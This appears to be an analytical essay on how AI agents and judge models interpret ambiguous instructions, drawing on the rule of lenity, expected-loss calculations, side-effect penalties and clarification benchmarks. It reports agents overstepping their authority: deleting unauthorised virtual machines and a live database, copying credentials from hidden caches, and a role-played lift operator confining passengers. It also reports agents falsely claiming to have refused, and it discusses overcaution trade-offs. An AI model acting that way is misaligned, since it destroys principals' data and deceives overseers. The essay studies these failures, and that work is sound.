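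In November 2026, the group behind the original experiment published a follow-up. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on 57 rules from the Model Spec. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against regulated advice when given that rule alone, but found no violation when given all 57. For each judge, presenting all the rules together significantly shifted the verdicts on at least 64 percent of them, almost always towards fewer violations. Human judges also read a provision in light of its neighbours, as Ginsburg did in *Yates*, but they have to explain how the neighbours change its meaning.

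Liao and colleagues also found that a judge's verdict on the full set of rules contradicted its verdicts on the individual rules in 40 to 80 percent of conversations. This is less serious than it sounds, because small error rates add up over many checks. A judge that wrongly found a violation in 1 percent of checks would do so at least once in 44 percent of conversations if it made 57 independent checks in each.

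Clearer rules seem to help more than canons do. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) gave models either a one-paragraph definition of a category such as harassment or a much longer document, which for harassment ran to more than 300 lines. Pairs of models given the paragraphs disagreed about as many as 66 conversations in 1,000, while the strongest models given the long documents disagreed about fewer than 3. Writing a longer definition is more like Congress amending a statute than a court applying a canon. Both researchers work for Cisco's AI security business, and most ordinary conversations are easy to classify, but the improvement is large.

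### Agreement is not correctness

If all five judges make the same mistake, the entropy of their judgments is zero. This could well have happened in the experiment by He and colleagues, whose five models came from only three companies. Berlin and Swanda warn that models from one family share biases, so agreement among such models does not prove that a rule is clear.

In a second experiment, He and colleagues had a model rewrite disputed rules until different interpretive strategies led to the same verdict. Such rewriting can produce agreement by changing what a rule means. One method turned a rule about minimising long-term risks for humanity into a requirement that every response include a "safety-promoting song or rhyme". Judges can easily agree about whether a reply contains a song. Human reviewers rejected this version, and He and colleagues concluded that people need to check such revisions.

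Most reviewers let a subtler change through. The original rule required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, and the revision said it must not "promote or condone" them. Entropy fell from 0.27 to 0.03. But the original seems to require a model to speak against torture, while the revision only stops it from speaking in favour of it. The revision may well be the better rule, but consistency among judges is not evidence that the rule's authors meant it.

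### Permissions and prohibitions

For an AI agent, a narrow reading is cautious only if the text grants a permission. Narrow readings sound cautious because in criminal law they keep people out of prison.

Suppose an agent handles a company's bills, and its principal writes, "You may pay contractors or suppliers owed less than £1,000." A contractor sends a bill for £6,000. As with the ferry passenger's knife, the limit might apply to both nouns or only to the second. On the narrow reading it applies to both, so the permission does not cover the bill and the agent leaves it unpaid. On the broad reading it applies only to suppliers, so the agent may pay. Wrongly choosing the narrow reading makes the contractor wait a few days, while wrongly choosing the broad one sends out £6,000 that may be hard to recover.

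Suppose instead that the agent has general authority to pay bills, but the principal has written, "Do not pay contractors or suppliers owed more than £1,000 without my approval." A contractor sends a bill for £600. The narrow reading again applies the limit to both nouns, but this time the prohibition doesn't cover the bill, so the agent pays at once. Under the broad reading, every payment to a contractor needs approval, so the agent waits, which makes the broad reading the less drastic one in this case.

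The series-qualifier canon gives the narrow reading in both cases. An agent that always followed it, or always preferred narrow readings, would hold back the £6,000 and send the £600. A broad reading of a duty to act, such as a duty to prevent harm, can also push an agent into drastic action. For example, when GPT-4 played a lift operator for He and colleagues, it shut two passengers in to protect them from an epidemic.

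### Who stands in the defendant's place

A criminal statute forbids citizens to do something and permits officials to punish them if they do, so reading it narrowly protects citizens by limiting what officials can do. Gorsuch's example in *Wooden* was a sheriff who seizes a home under a loosely written law. An agent that spends money or sends messages for someone else also exercises power, so it is in the sheriff's position. The defendant's counterpart is whoever would suffer if the agent acted on a mistaken reading, whether the principal or an outsider. Applying lenity would then mean reading the agent's permissions narrowly and its prohibitions broadly, since both choices protect that person.

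During training, a judge that resolved every doubt in the agent's favour would teach it that unclear prohibitions do not bind it. This is a reason not to treat the agent as the defendant, even though the judge examines its answers for violations.

The comparison is weaker when waiting also hurts someone. The contractor may need the £6,000 this week, but a court applying lenity does not weigh the defendant's interests against those of someone who needs the broad reading.

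Legislative supremacy corresponds fairly well to the principal's right to decide what the agent may do. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Agents must stay within the authority they receive, but the instructions that define it are nearly always open to interpretation. An agent that stretches an unclear permission gives itself authority, much as Marshall would have done had he extended "high seas" to a river. Elhauge's argument about legislatures also applies, probably more strongly, because a principal whose agent does too little will usually notice and correct it within hours, while an outsider harmed by an agent that did too much may have no way to complain.

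This works for a company's instructions about its own bills, but less well for a developer's constitution, which affects millions of people who did not elect the developer. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points out that Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models, and that the company has confirmed that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same one. A legislature can also exempt the army from a law, but voters can remove the legislators.

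The fair notice rationale for lenity applies only partly to AI agents. An agent does not need a warning to plan its life and avoid prison. Unclear rules produce inconsistent training signals, which make it harder for a model to learn what the rules require, but this is an engineering problem rather than an injustice. The people affected by an agent's actions have a better claim to notice, because they should be able to predict from its published rules what it will do to them. They cannot do this if the interpretation of a rule depends on which model reads it or how many other rules that model has to read.

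### Legal alignment and its critics

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, call this kind of borrowing from law "legal alignment". They define it as research on designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. An AI system might obey the law, for example by refusing to commit fraud. It might use legal methods of interpretation to apply its own rules, as in the experiment by He and colleagues. Or its designers might copy legal structures, such as the duties an agent owes a principal.

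Kolt and colleagues argue mainly from legitimacy, because democratic lawmaking is more open and accountable than a company's drafting process. They also think courts have better tools than developers for handling unclear language, and they present legal alignment as a minimum to combine with other methods. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2025) goes further and treats models as close counterparts of judges, since both must apply general language to cases its drafters did not foresee.

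The argument from legitimacy supports obeying the law more than it supports using canons. A canon does not make a company's rule democratic. The evidence that canons help is also thin. Kolt and colleagues cite an experiment by He and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote Kolt's survey, and later tests of newer models mostly measured other things. Even human judges who share canons often disagree, as they did in *Yates* and *Lockhart*. *Speaking of Language* (2026) raises the more basic question of whether the canons accurately describe how people use language, and suggests that models probably help legal interpreters most by generating arguments on both sides.

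Other critics worry about models that apply rules too consistently. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the governing law in every test case, while human judges sometimes departed from it. Some of those departures may have been legitimate uses of discretion, so the models' perfect compliance is not clearly an improvement.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises the objection that matters most for lenity. A model asked what a contested word means tends to return one meaning as if it were a fact and omit the rival readings. Lenity can help only if the interpreter notices that there are two readings. The court of appeals in *Yates* never considered the rule because it thought "tangible object" unambiguously covered fish. Similarly, an agent told to resolve doubts cautiously would have no doubt to resolve if it saw only the broad reading of its permission,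 and it would pay the £6,000 bill.

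## An instruction to clean up a database: finding the less drastic reading

An agent that notices two readings of its instruction still has to choose one. Suppose a manager writes to her company's agent, "Clean up the old customer records by tonight." She might want the agent to delete the records, or to archive them by moving them to cheaper storage from which staff can restore them. From her earlier messages, the agent estimates a 0.7 probability that she meant deletion and a 0.3 probability that she meant archiving. It cannot reach her before tonight.

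If the agent archives records that she wanted deleted, someone has to delete them tomorrow, which is a loss of 5 in arbitrary units. If it deletes records that she wanted to keep, the company can never recover them, which is a loss of 100. Doing nothing makes the job late, which is a loss of 8 under either reading, and a correct guess has a loss of 0. The expected loss of each action is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability.

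| Action | Cost if she meant deletion (0.7) | Cost if she meant archiving (0.3) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Delete | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| Do nothing | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The agent should archive, although it thinks she probably meant delete. Over a hundred such instructions, always archiving would be wrong seventy times and do 350 units of harm in total, while always deleting would be wrong only thirty times but do 3,000.

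### How sure the agent must be before it deletes

Let q be the probability that the manager meant archiving. Archiving has an expected loss of 5(1 − q), and deleting has one of 100q. They are equal when

100q = 5(1 − q), so q = 5/105, or about 4.8 percent.

The agent should therefore delete only if it is more than 95.2 percent confident that she meant deletion. Doing nothing is never the best choice, because the loss from archiving is at most 5.

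This threshold is stricter than all three rules compared in the ferry case. At 70 percent confidence, the agent would archive only under the rule that requires 90 percent. At 93 percent, it would delete under all three, although archiving would still have the lower expected loss.

The difference arises because lenity's triggers are fixed, while the 95.2 percent threshold depends on how bad each mistake would be. If a mistaken deletion is r times as bad as a mistaken archive, the agent must be at least r/(r + 1) confident before it deletes, and here r is 20. By the same formula, a judge who requires 90 percent confidence in effect treats a mistaken harsh reading as nine times as bad as a mistaken lenient one, whether the defendant faces a fine or fifteen years in prison. Courts have a reason to keep the trigger constant, since a statute should mean the same for everybody. An agent's reading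 of one message binds nobody else, so the agent can be more careful when more is at stake. If a nightly backup lowered the loss for a mistaken deletion from 100 to 10, deleting would have an expected loss of 3, slightly less than archiving.

All this assumes that the agent's confidence is accurate. Suppose it is 97 percent confident that the user wants deletion whenever it sees messages like this one, but is right only 80 percent of the time. It will delete, and its average loss will be 20, compared with 4 if it had archived. When the possible losses are this unequal, an agent that has reason to distrust its own estimates should archive.

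### When waiting does the damage

Archiving is attractive in this example partly because delay is cheap. Now suppose that if the manager meant deletion, it was because of a legal deadline at midnight, and that records the company still holds tomorrow will cost it 200 in fines and claims. The company still holds archived records, so archiving no longer buys time. The expected losses become:

- Archiving: 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 0 = 140
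- Doing nothing: 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 8 = 142.4
- Deleting: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 100 = 30

Deleting is now much the best choice, and it remains the best as long as archiving is less than two-thirds likely. An agent that was 60 percent sure the manager wanted an archive should still delete. (If it learned of the deadline from a reliable source, it should also raise its estimate that she meant deletion.)

The less drastic reading is the one that does less harm if it proves mistaken. That reading is now deletion, because the harm from a mistaken deletion is 100 and the harm from a mistaken archive is 200. An agent trained simply to avoid deleting things would choose badly here, even though archiving still looks milder.

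The result is uncomfortable because an agent may destroy records on a reading it thinks is probably wrong. Marshall refused in *Wiltberger* to extend a statute even though Congress would almost certainly have wanted him to, and a manager could similarly object that she never authorised a deletion. The calculation is easier to accept if the agent considers only readings that her words can support, as a court applying lenity must. The agent should also have good evidence that waiting would cause harm, such as a statute and a date, because otherwise it could justify almost any action by imagining a large enough disaster.

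### What makes a reading drastic

In practice, nobody tells the agent how bad each outcome would be. It has to judge from things such as whether anyone can undo the action, how much it affects and how far the result differs from doing nothing. Different tests can make different readings look less drastic. Suppose "old customer records" could mean any of three groups, and a scheduled job deletes expired records every midnight.

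| Reading | Records affected | Can staff undo it? | Difference from doing nothing, by morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete closed accounts | 40 | No | 40 records gone |
| Archive inactive accounts | 20,000 | Yes, within an hour | 20,000 records moved |
| Delete expired records | 5,000 | No | None |

An agent that gives most weight to reversibility will archive the inactive accounts. One that tries to affect the fewest records will delete the 40 closed accounts. One that compares the result with doing nothing will delete the expired records, which would have disappeared at midnight anyway.

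Reversibility is probably the best guide when the agent's estimates are poor, because the manager can still correct a reversible mistake. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that in a task with many steps, an early irreversible action also limits every later correction. But the agent has to consider effects outside the database too. Even if staff can restore an archive within an hour, they can't undo a deadline they missed because the data was unavailable.

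The size of an instruction's effect may not be obvious from its wording. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) tested agents on maintaining computer systems. When the task was to change a self-contained object, such as a file or a branch of code, the agents exceeded the task's scope in 14 to 38 percent of runs, depending on the kind of task. On the two kinds that involved shared machinery, such as traffic routing and alerts, they did so in 60 and 77 percent of runs, because changing one setting there affects many other things.

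### Compared with what?

To measure how far an action departs from doing nothing, we need to define doing nothing. A court applying lenity has an obvious baseline, because a person stays free unless the state convicts her. Researchers looked for an equivalent baseline when they tried to stop AI systems from causing side effects, which are changes the task does not require.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, which here is the database as it was when the manager wrote. But an agent penalized for every departure from that state would have a reason to stop the midnight job and block colleagues from editing records. Another baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. With that baseline, an agent asked to rescue the expired records from the midnight job could reduce its penalty by rescuing them and then deleting them itself.

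*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) instead compares each action with doing nothing from the agent's current state. The penalty depends on how much harder the action makes it to reach other states. Deletion therefore gets a larger penalty than archiving, because the company can't recover deleted records but can restore archived ones in an hour.

This baseline fails when doing nothing is dangerous. A driver who does nothing on a bend leaves the road, so a driving agent would get no penalty for crashing there. A better comparison would be a driver who follows the road, but the right default differs from task to task and is hard to define in general. The method also treats all states alike unless the designer adds weights, although people care much more about some states than others.

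*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) measured lost opportunities by goals rather than states. Under this method, the designer chooses several auxiliary goals, and the agent pays a penalty for changing how well it could pursue them:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the best score the agent could still achieve on goal i after taking action a in state s, and a₀ is the baseline action, such as doing nothing. Suppose the auxiliary goals are writing to former customers, reporting past sales and freeing storage, and that the agent could score 10, 10 and 2 on them if it did nothing. Archiving changes the scores to 9, 9 and 6, for a penalty of 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. Deleting changes them to 0, 0 and 8, for a penalty of 26.

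The extra storage adds to the penalty because the formula counts gains as well as losses. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which revisits the method, this helps remove incentives to manipulate or preserve particular abilities.

The agent multiplies the penalty by a constant, λ, and subtracts the result from its reward for the main task. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that in simple simulated environments, such agents did their tasks and avoided side effects even with randomly chosen auxiliary goals. But when the baseline is doing nothing, the penalty for doing nothing is always zero, even on the night of the deadline, when the expected loss from doing nothing is 142.4. The fine can influence the agent only through the main reward, so if the designer sets λ too high, the agent will let the deadline pass.

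These methods are hard to apply to an agent working in a company's computer systems. The 2018 method, for example, calculated how reachable each state was from every other and used a simulator to work out the baseline. Developers of language-model agents have mostly relied on training, permission settings and monitoring instead.

### Two passengers in a lift

The lift conversation that He and colleagues published shows how much depends on the baseline. GPT-4 played a lift operator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. One passenger told it that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown, and then a couple got in and insisted on going to the lobby. The model closed the doors and kept the lift where it was. It could also have left the doors open until the couple got out, taken them to the lobby and let them out, or taken them there without opening the doors.

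After eight hours the couple had stopped shouting and were waiting quietly. After sixteen they had tried to pry the doors open, and one was crying. Each time the model took no new action, although the second time it suggested alerting the building's management or the emergency services. He et al. write in their introduction that the model eventually released the couple, but the dialogue they print ends with the doors still shut.

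An idle lift normally stands still with its doors closed, so a penalty for each departure from doing nothing would have applied when the model closed the doors but not during the sixteen hours that followed. Under a baseline in which the passengers can walk out, each of those hours would have counted as an intervention. Reversibility is also misleading here, because the model could have opened the doors at any moment but could not have given the couple back their sixteen hours.

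Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm "through inaction", and the model read that duty broadly enough to override what the couple wanted. Its reasoning resembles the deadline calculation, with the virus in place of the fine. But the model's evidence was one passenger's remark, and opening the doors in the lobby would not have forced anyone into the street. The model could also have left the doors open and let the couple decide. (GPT-4 was playing a part in a written story in August 2024, so the episode is poor evidence of how current agents behave.)

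### Destructive steps by real agents

Agents have also destroyed real data, though usually by going beyond limits that were fairly clear. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an incident from the company's own use of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software), labelled 1, 2 and 3 in the summary. When the model could not find those names where it looked, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some work on machine 6 might be lost, and stopped when the user objected.

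OpenAI attributes such behaviour to overeagerness and to reading instructions "too permissively", so that the model assumes it may do anything that nobody has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited. This applies the rule of lenity as if the agent were the defendant. But even a very broad reading of "1, 2 and 3" does not include 5, 6 and 7. The model disregarded a clear limit by extending its permission to similar objects, much as a court that punishes by analogy extends a criminal law to similar conduct.

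Another incident in the same document is a closer example of reading an instruction broadly. A user asked the model to keep a data-processing job running. When the job could not read its files, the model searched hidden caches for login credentials and copied them to another machine. The user specified a goal but not the means, and the model treated that as permission to use any means available.

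The case of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, is more disputed. On April 24, 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential problem while working in a staging environment, a test copy of a system. According to SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds*, the agent used an access token with broad permissions to delete the live database and its backups in a single request to the company's hosting provider.

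Ji and colleagues attribute the deletion to an underspecified instruction, which did not confine the agent to the staging environment. But *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent also had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked. If so, the agent had no grounds to treat silence about the live database as permission, and it again disregarded a clear limit. The agent's confession, quoted in the headline of Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, agrees with this, although a model's account of why it acted is weak evidence. Fortune (2025) reported a similar incident in July 2025, in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes.

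A rule for choosing between readings would probably not have prevented these deletions, since the agents already had instructions that ruled them out. It also would not prevent accidents. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 accidentally wiped some users' home directories while trying to redirect a variable to a temporary folder. An access token that could not delete live data would have protected PocketOS no matter how the agent read its instructions.

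### How often agents overstep

Ji and colleagues' experiment isolates the effect of unclear wording better than these incidents do. The researchers wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting an outdated branch of code. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action and its target, and in how much damage a mistake could do, but the correct action stayed the same. The researchers compared the system before and after each run. This check is more reliable than an agent's own report, since *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

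Across five combinations of model and software, the agents touched the wrong object or did more than necessary in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which they acted. The share of their actions that were correct and stayed within bounds fell from 67.9 percent when the instruction named the target exactly to 8.6 percent when it described the target most vaguely.

An agent that weighed expected losses would act less often when a mistake could do more damage. These agents acted almost equally often, in 65.5 percent of runs when the instruction described a contained, low-impact setting and 64.0 percent when it described a shared or live system. Ji and colleagues tested small or older models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and let them act without human confirmation, so today's best agents may make fewer errors. The tested agents' indifference to damage is harder to dismiss because it appeared in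 all five combinations.

In OpenAI's own tests, newer models do not always do better. One test measures whether a model can finish a task without overwriting the user's changes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding such damage, slightly below the 0.88 of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Both scored only 0.44 for avoiding damage and also completing the task correctly. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 to work more independently, without the extra cautionary prompts it used in testing earlier models.

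GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was a clear improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks in which monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as with Sol. In another test, on difficult or impossible tasks, OpenAI found that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, while Astra never did. The company cautions that a lack of failures in its tests does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that later in September the company decided not to release the next Astra model because the model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks.

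## The same instruction when the agent can ask

Unlike a court, an agent that can reach its principal can ask what the words meant. The judge in the ferry case cannot ask the legislature whether it wanted to ban pocketknives. Some members who voted for the statute may have left office, the rest can speak for the legislature only by passing another law, and the passenger is entitled to a verdict in the meantime.

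In France, a statute of August 1790 told courts to ask the legislature whenever they thought a law needed interpreting, a procedure known as the *référé législatif*. The revolutionaries distrusted judges and did not want them making law under the name of interpretation. Under a second statute later that year, a question had to go to the legislature to be settled if the new national court, the Tribunal de cassation, had overturned two judgments in a case and a third court ruled the same way as the first two.

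Courts used the voluntary procedure too readily. Jean-Étienne-Marie Portalis, one of the drafters of the Civil Code, complained in 1801 that judges were sending people to the legislature whenever a law seemed obscure, and noted that the Tribunal de cassation treated this as a denial of justice. He also objected that a legislature that intervenes in an ongoing dispute is acting as a judge who answers to nobody. The Civil Code of 1804 made judges liable to prosecution if they refused to decide a case because the law was silent or unclear. The compulsory procedure survived in changing forms until 1837, when the *Loi relative à l'autorité des arrêts rendus par la Cour de cassation* (catalogued by Criminocorpus) gave that court the last word on such disputes.

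Portalis's constitutional objection does not apply to asking the manager who told her agent to clean up the old customer records. She wrote the instruction and can explain it in a sentence. But she may be slow to answer, and an agent can refer too many questions to her, as French judges did to the legislature.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose there is no legal deadline at midnight, and the agent still thinks it 70 percent likely that she wants the records deleted and 30 percent likely that she wants them archived. If it archives them without asking, the expected loss is 3.5. If she is certain to answer, asking lets the agent do what she wants and reduces that loss to zero, so the agent should ask if the loss from interrupting her is less than 3.5.

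She might not answer in time. Suppose she does only half the time, the interruption adds 1 to the loss, and the agent archives the records if it gets no reply. The expected loss is 1 + 0.5 × 3.5 = 2.75, which is still lower than the expected loss from not asking.

More generally, let L be the expected loss of the agent's best action without an answer, p the probability that an answer arrives in time, and c the cost of interrupting. Asking has an expected loss of c + (1 − p)L, so the agent should ask when

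pL > c.

If the interruption counts as a loss of 1, the agent should ask when the manager is at least 29 percent likely to reply. The formula assumes that her answer settles the matter and waiting for it does no harm.

L can be large even when one reading is much more likely than the other. If deletion and archiving were equally likely, archiving would have an expected loss of 2.5, so an answer would be worth 2.5. If the agent were 95 percent sure that she wanted deletion, an answer would be worth 4.75, because archiving would almost certainly be wrong and deleting would still be too risky. An agent that asked only when it could do no more than guess, which is when some judges apply lenity, would miss the cases where asking helps most.

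The agent could also archive the records immediately and tell her what it did. Suppose reading the message is a loss of 0.5 to her, and a mistaken archive is now a loss of 2 instead of 5 because she can order the deletion with a one-word reply. The expected loss is 0.5 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.9. That is lower than when the agent asks a manager who replies half the time, but higher than the loss of 1 when it asks one who always replies. The message has to reach her before anyone relies on the records being gone.

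### Whether agents notice the gap

None of this helps an agent that does not notice the ambiguity. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 500 real reports of software problems. GPT-4o shortened each report, removing details that a programmer would need, and played a user who had the full version. When required to ask questions, all six models solved more problems from the shortened reports than they did without asking. Claude Sonnet 4 made the best use of the answers and reached 89 percent of its success rate on the full reports.

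In another test, the agents received either the full or the shortened version of a report and could choose whether to ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4, told only that it could ask if anything was unclear, asked nothing about 44 percent of the shortened reports and asked needlessly about 8 percent of the full ones. When the researchers told it that questions were critical to success, those figures fell to 18 and 3 percent. By contrast, Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the prompt, and Llama 3.1 70B, told to check that it had everything it needed, asked about 95 percent of the complete reports.

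*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on 300 software and database tasks, each with three to five gaps that an agent could fill only by asking. One task was to count "quick pit stops" without a definition of "quick". The table gives the results for the database tasks, counting a task as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

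| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

The GPT models mostly guessed. Gemini asked about nearly as many gaps as Claude did, but almost two-thirds of its questions were irrelevant. One missed gap was enough to fail a task, so the drop in tasks solved makes the agents' questioning look worse than it was. An agent with a 61 percent chance of asking about each of four gaps would ask about all four only about 14 percent of the time.

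Current models can gain a great deal from asking questions when told to. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the 100 tasks in *SWE-Clar* from real freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. An agent could ask a simulated client as many questions as it chose, then had to build the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6 percent of the tasks without asking anything, 49 percent after asking, and 75 percent when given the complete requirements at the start. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, passing 67 percent after asking. Because the instructions required the agents to clarify important details, these results show how much answers help but not whether the agents know when to ask.

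Agents that decide for themselves whether to ask still miss important questions and ask unnecessary ones. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, when simply prompted to clarify programming tasks, asked only 15 percent of the important questions, though 59 percent of the questions it did ask were important. With an older questioning method, GPT-5-mini asked 37 percent of the important questions, but about six in seven of its questions were unnecessary. According to *SWE-Journey* (2026), Claude Opus 5 asks often, while GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes starts building despite prompts to ask first.

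Ji and colleagues tested agents on maintaining computer systems and found that the agents asked more often when the instruction was vague about which object to change. The possible damage made little difference. Claude Haiku 4.5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, asked in 42 percent of runs when the setting was contained and 47 percent when it was shared or live. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives an agent a specific question to ask, while a warning of danger does not. That may explain the behaviour but doesn't justify it, since L grows with the damage a wrong guess would do.

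Unstated restrictions are even harder for agents to handle. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed different kinds of information from 48 tasks and ran five models in four agent programs. The agents finished the task in 14 percent of runs when the goal was missing and in 77.5 percent when a restriction was missing, slightly more than with full instructions. But whenever they finished a task with a missing restriction, they broke that restriction. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions the agents did ask would have raised the success rate from 12.5 to 36.6 percent for missing goals, but only from 0 to 3.2 percent for missing restrictions.

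The restrictions covered things such as access to protected information, and breaking one is just as bad for the people it protects if the agent didn't know about it. That is why an agent can be faulted for breaking a rule nobody had told it, though this may seem unfair. An agent that assumes it may do anything it hasn't been told not to do will see no reason to ask.

### What developers tell their models

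In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in the missing details of an instruction themselves while carefully controlling side effects.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models need to understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

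Anthropic's January 2026 constitution takes much the same approach. It tells Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to ask someone a question without stopping work, or to make choices that people can see and reverse. It should be especially careful about destructive actions, because pausing for confirmation is usually most worth the delay just before one.

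In the database case, both companies' rules would allow the agent to archive the records and report that it had done so, and would favour checking with the manager before deleting anything. Neither company tells its models always to choose the narrow reading. This fits the calculation above, in which archiving is the best default only because of how much harm each of the two mistakes would do.

The rules are less helpful in close cases. "As appropriate" gives an agent no threshold, just as "grievous" gave judges none. A numerical threshold would probably not help much, because the agent would still have to estimate the losses. Worked examples could help, but Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Spec is that many of its added examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases.

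### Approval without reading

People often approve an agent's requests without reading them. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of permission prompts. The figure does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been fine, but Anthropic gave approval fatigue as a reason for introducing a mode with fewer prompts.

Asking can be worse than not asking if the manager approves requests without reading them. Suppose the agent asks, "May I delete the old customer records?" If the manager reads the question, she answers correctly. If she clicks "yes" without reading it, the agent deletes the records, which has an expected loss of 30. Let a be the probability that she approves without reading. Asking then has an expected loss of 1 + 30a, compared with 3.5 for archiving without asking. The two are equal when a is about 8 percent, so if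 she approves without reading more often than that, the agent should archive the records without asking.

The wording of the question matters. If the agent instead asks, "Should I delete these records permanently or archive them?", she cannot answer by clicking "yes". If she ignores the question, the agent archives the records.

Frequent questions also make careless approval more likely. Each interruption leaves the manager less attentive to the next, so an agent that asks about every file it renames makes its question about deletion less useful. This is a reason to train agents to judge what is worth asking, because prompting alone seems crude. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, report that the models they prompted to clarify either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Trinh and colleagues had more success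 training a model with rewards for finding gaps and for avoiding irrelevant questions. It improved at both asking questions and completing tasks.

### When nobody is there to answer

On a long task, the user may have gone home by the time a question comes up. One remedy is to ask early. In the conversations behind the freelance jobs in *SWE-Clar*, Li and colleagues found that an average of 69 percent of the requirements clients added after their first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation.

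An agent cannot ask about a problem it has not discovered. In the experiment by Trinh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11 percent when it had just the task description. A good compromise is to inspect first and then ask. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 4 usually explored the code before asking, and it recovered almost as much information with about four questions per task as Qwen 3 Coder did with six.

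*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three agents a tool for asking questions during simulated office work. GPT-5.2 used it in 52 percent of sessions, and its first question came, on average, 43 percent of the way through the work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used it in 23 percent of sessions, with its first question coming halfway through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never used it. A question halfway through is too late if the agent has already deleted the records, so the agent should inspect and do its reversible work first, and leave any irreversible step that depends on an unanswered question until the end.

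Users can also answer some questions in advance. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (September 2026) described always-on agents whose users can write standing rules, with a separate check before the agents act. If the manager sends the same instruction every month, a standing rule that settles its meaning is worth up to 12 × 3.5 = 42 over a year. That could justify an interruption that was not worthwhile for a single job.

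### Work left undone

A fixed preference for the narrow reading, or for stopping, can reduce successes as well as overstepping. Two of the agents that Ji and colleagues tested show this trade-off. DeepSeek-v4, running in a program called OpenCode, asked in only 1.7 percent of runs, did the right thing and nothing more in 36.8 percent, and overstepped in 46.3 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5, running in Claude Code, asked in 44.5 percent, did the right thing and nothing more in 21.4 percent, and overstepped in 27.0 percent.

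DeepSeek thus had 15.4 more clean successes per hundred runs than Claude, and 19.3 more oversteps. If questions and other unfinished runs count as zero, its bolder approach is worthwhile only if an overstep does less than about 80 percent as much harm as a clean success does good. That may be true when tidying a test folder, where someone can restore a lost file in a minute, but it is very unlikely when deleting customer records. The comparison undervalues Claude because nobody answered its questions in the experiment. It also doesn't isolate the effect of asking, since the two models differ in other ways.

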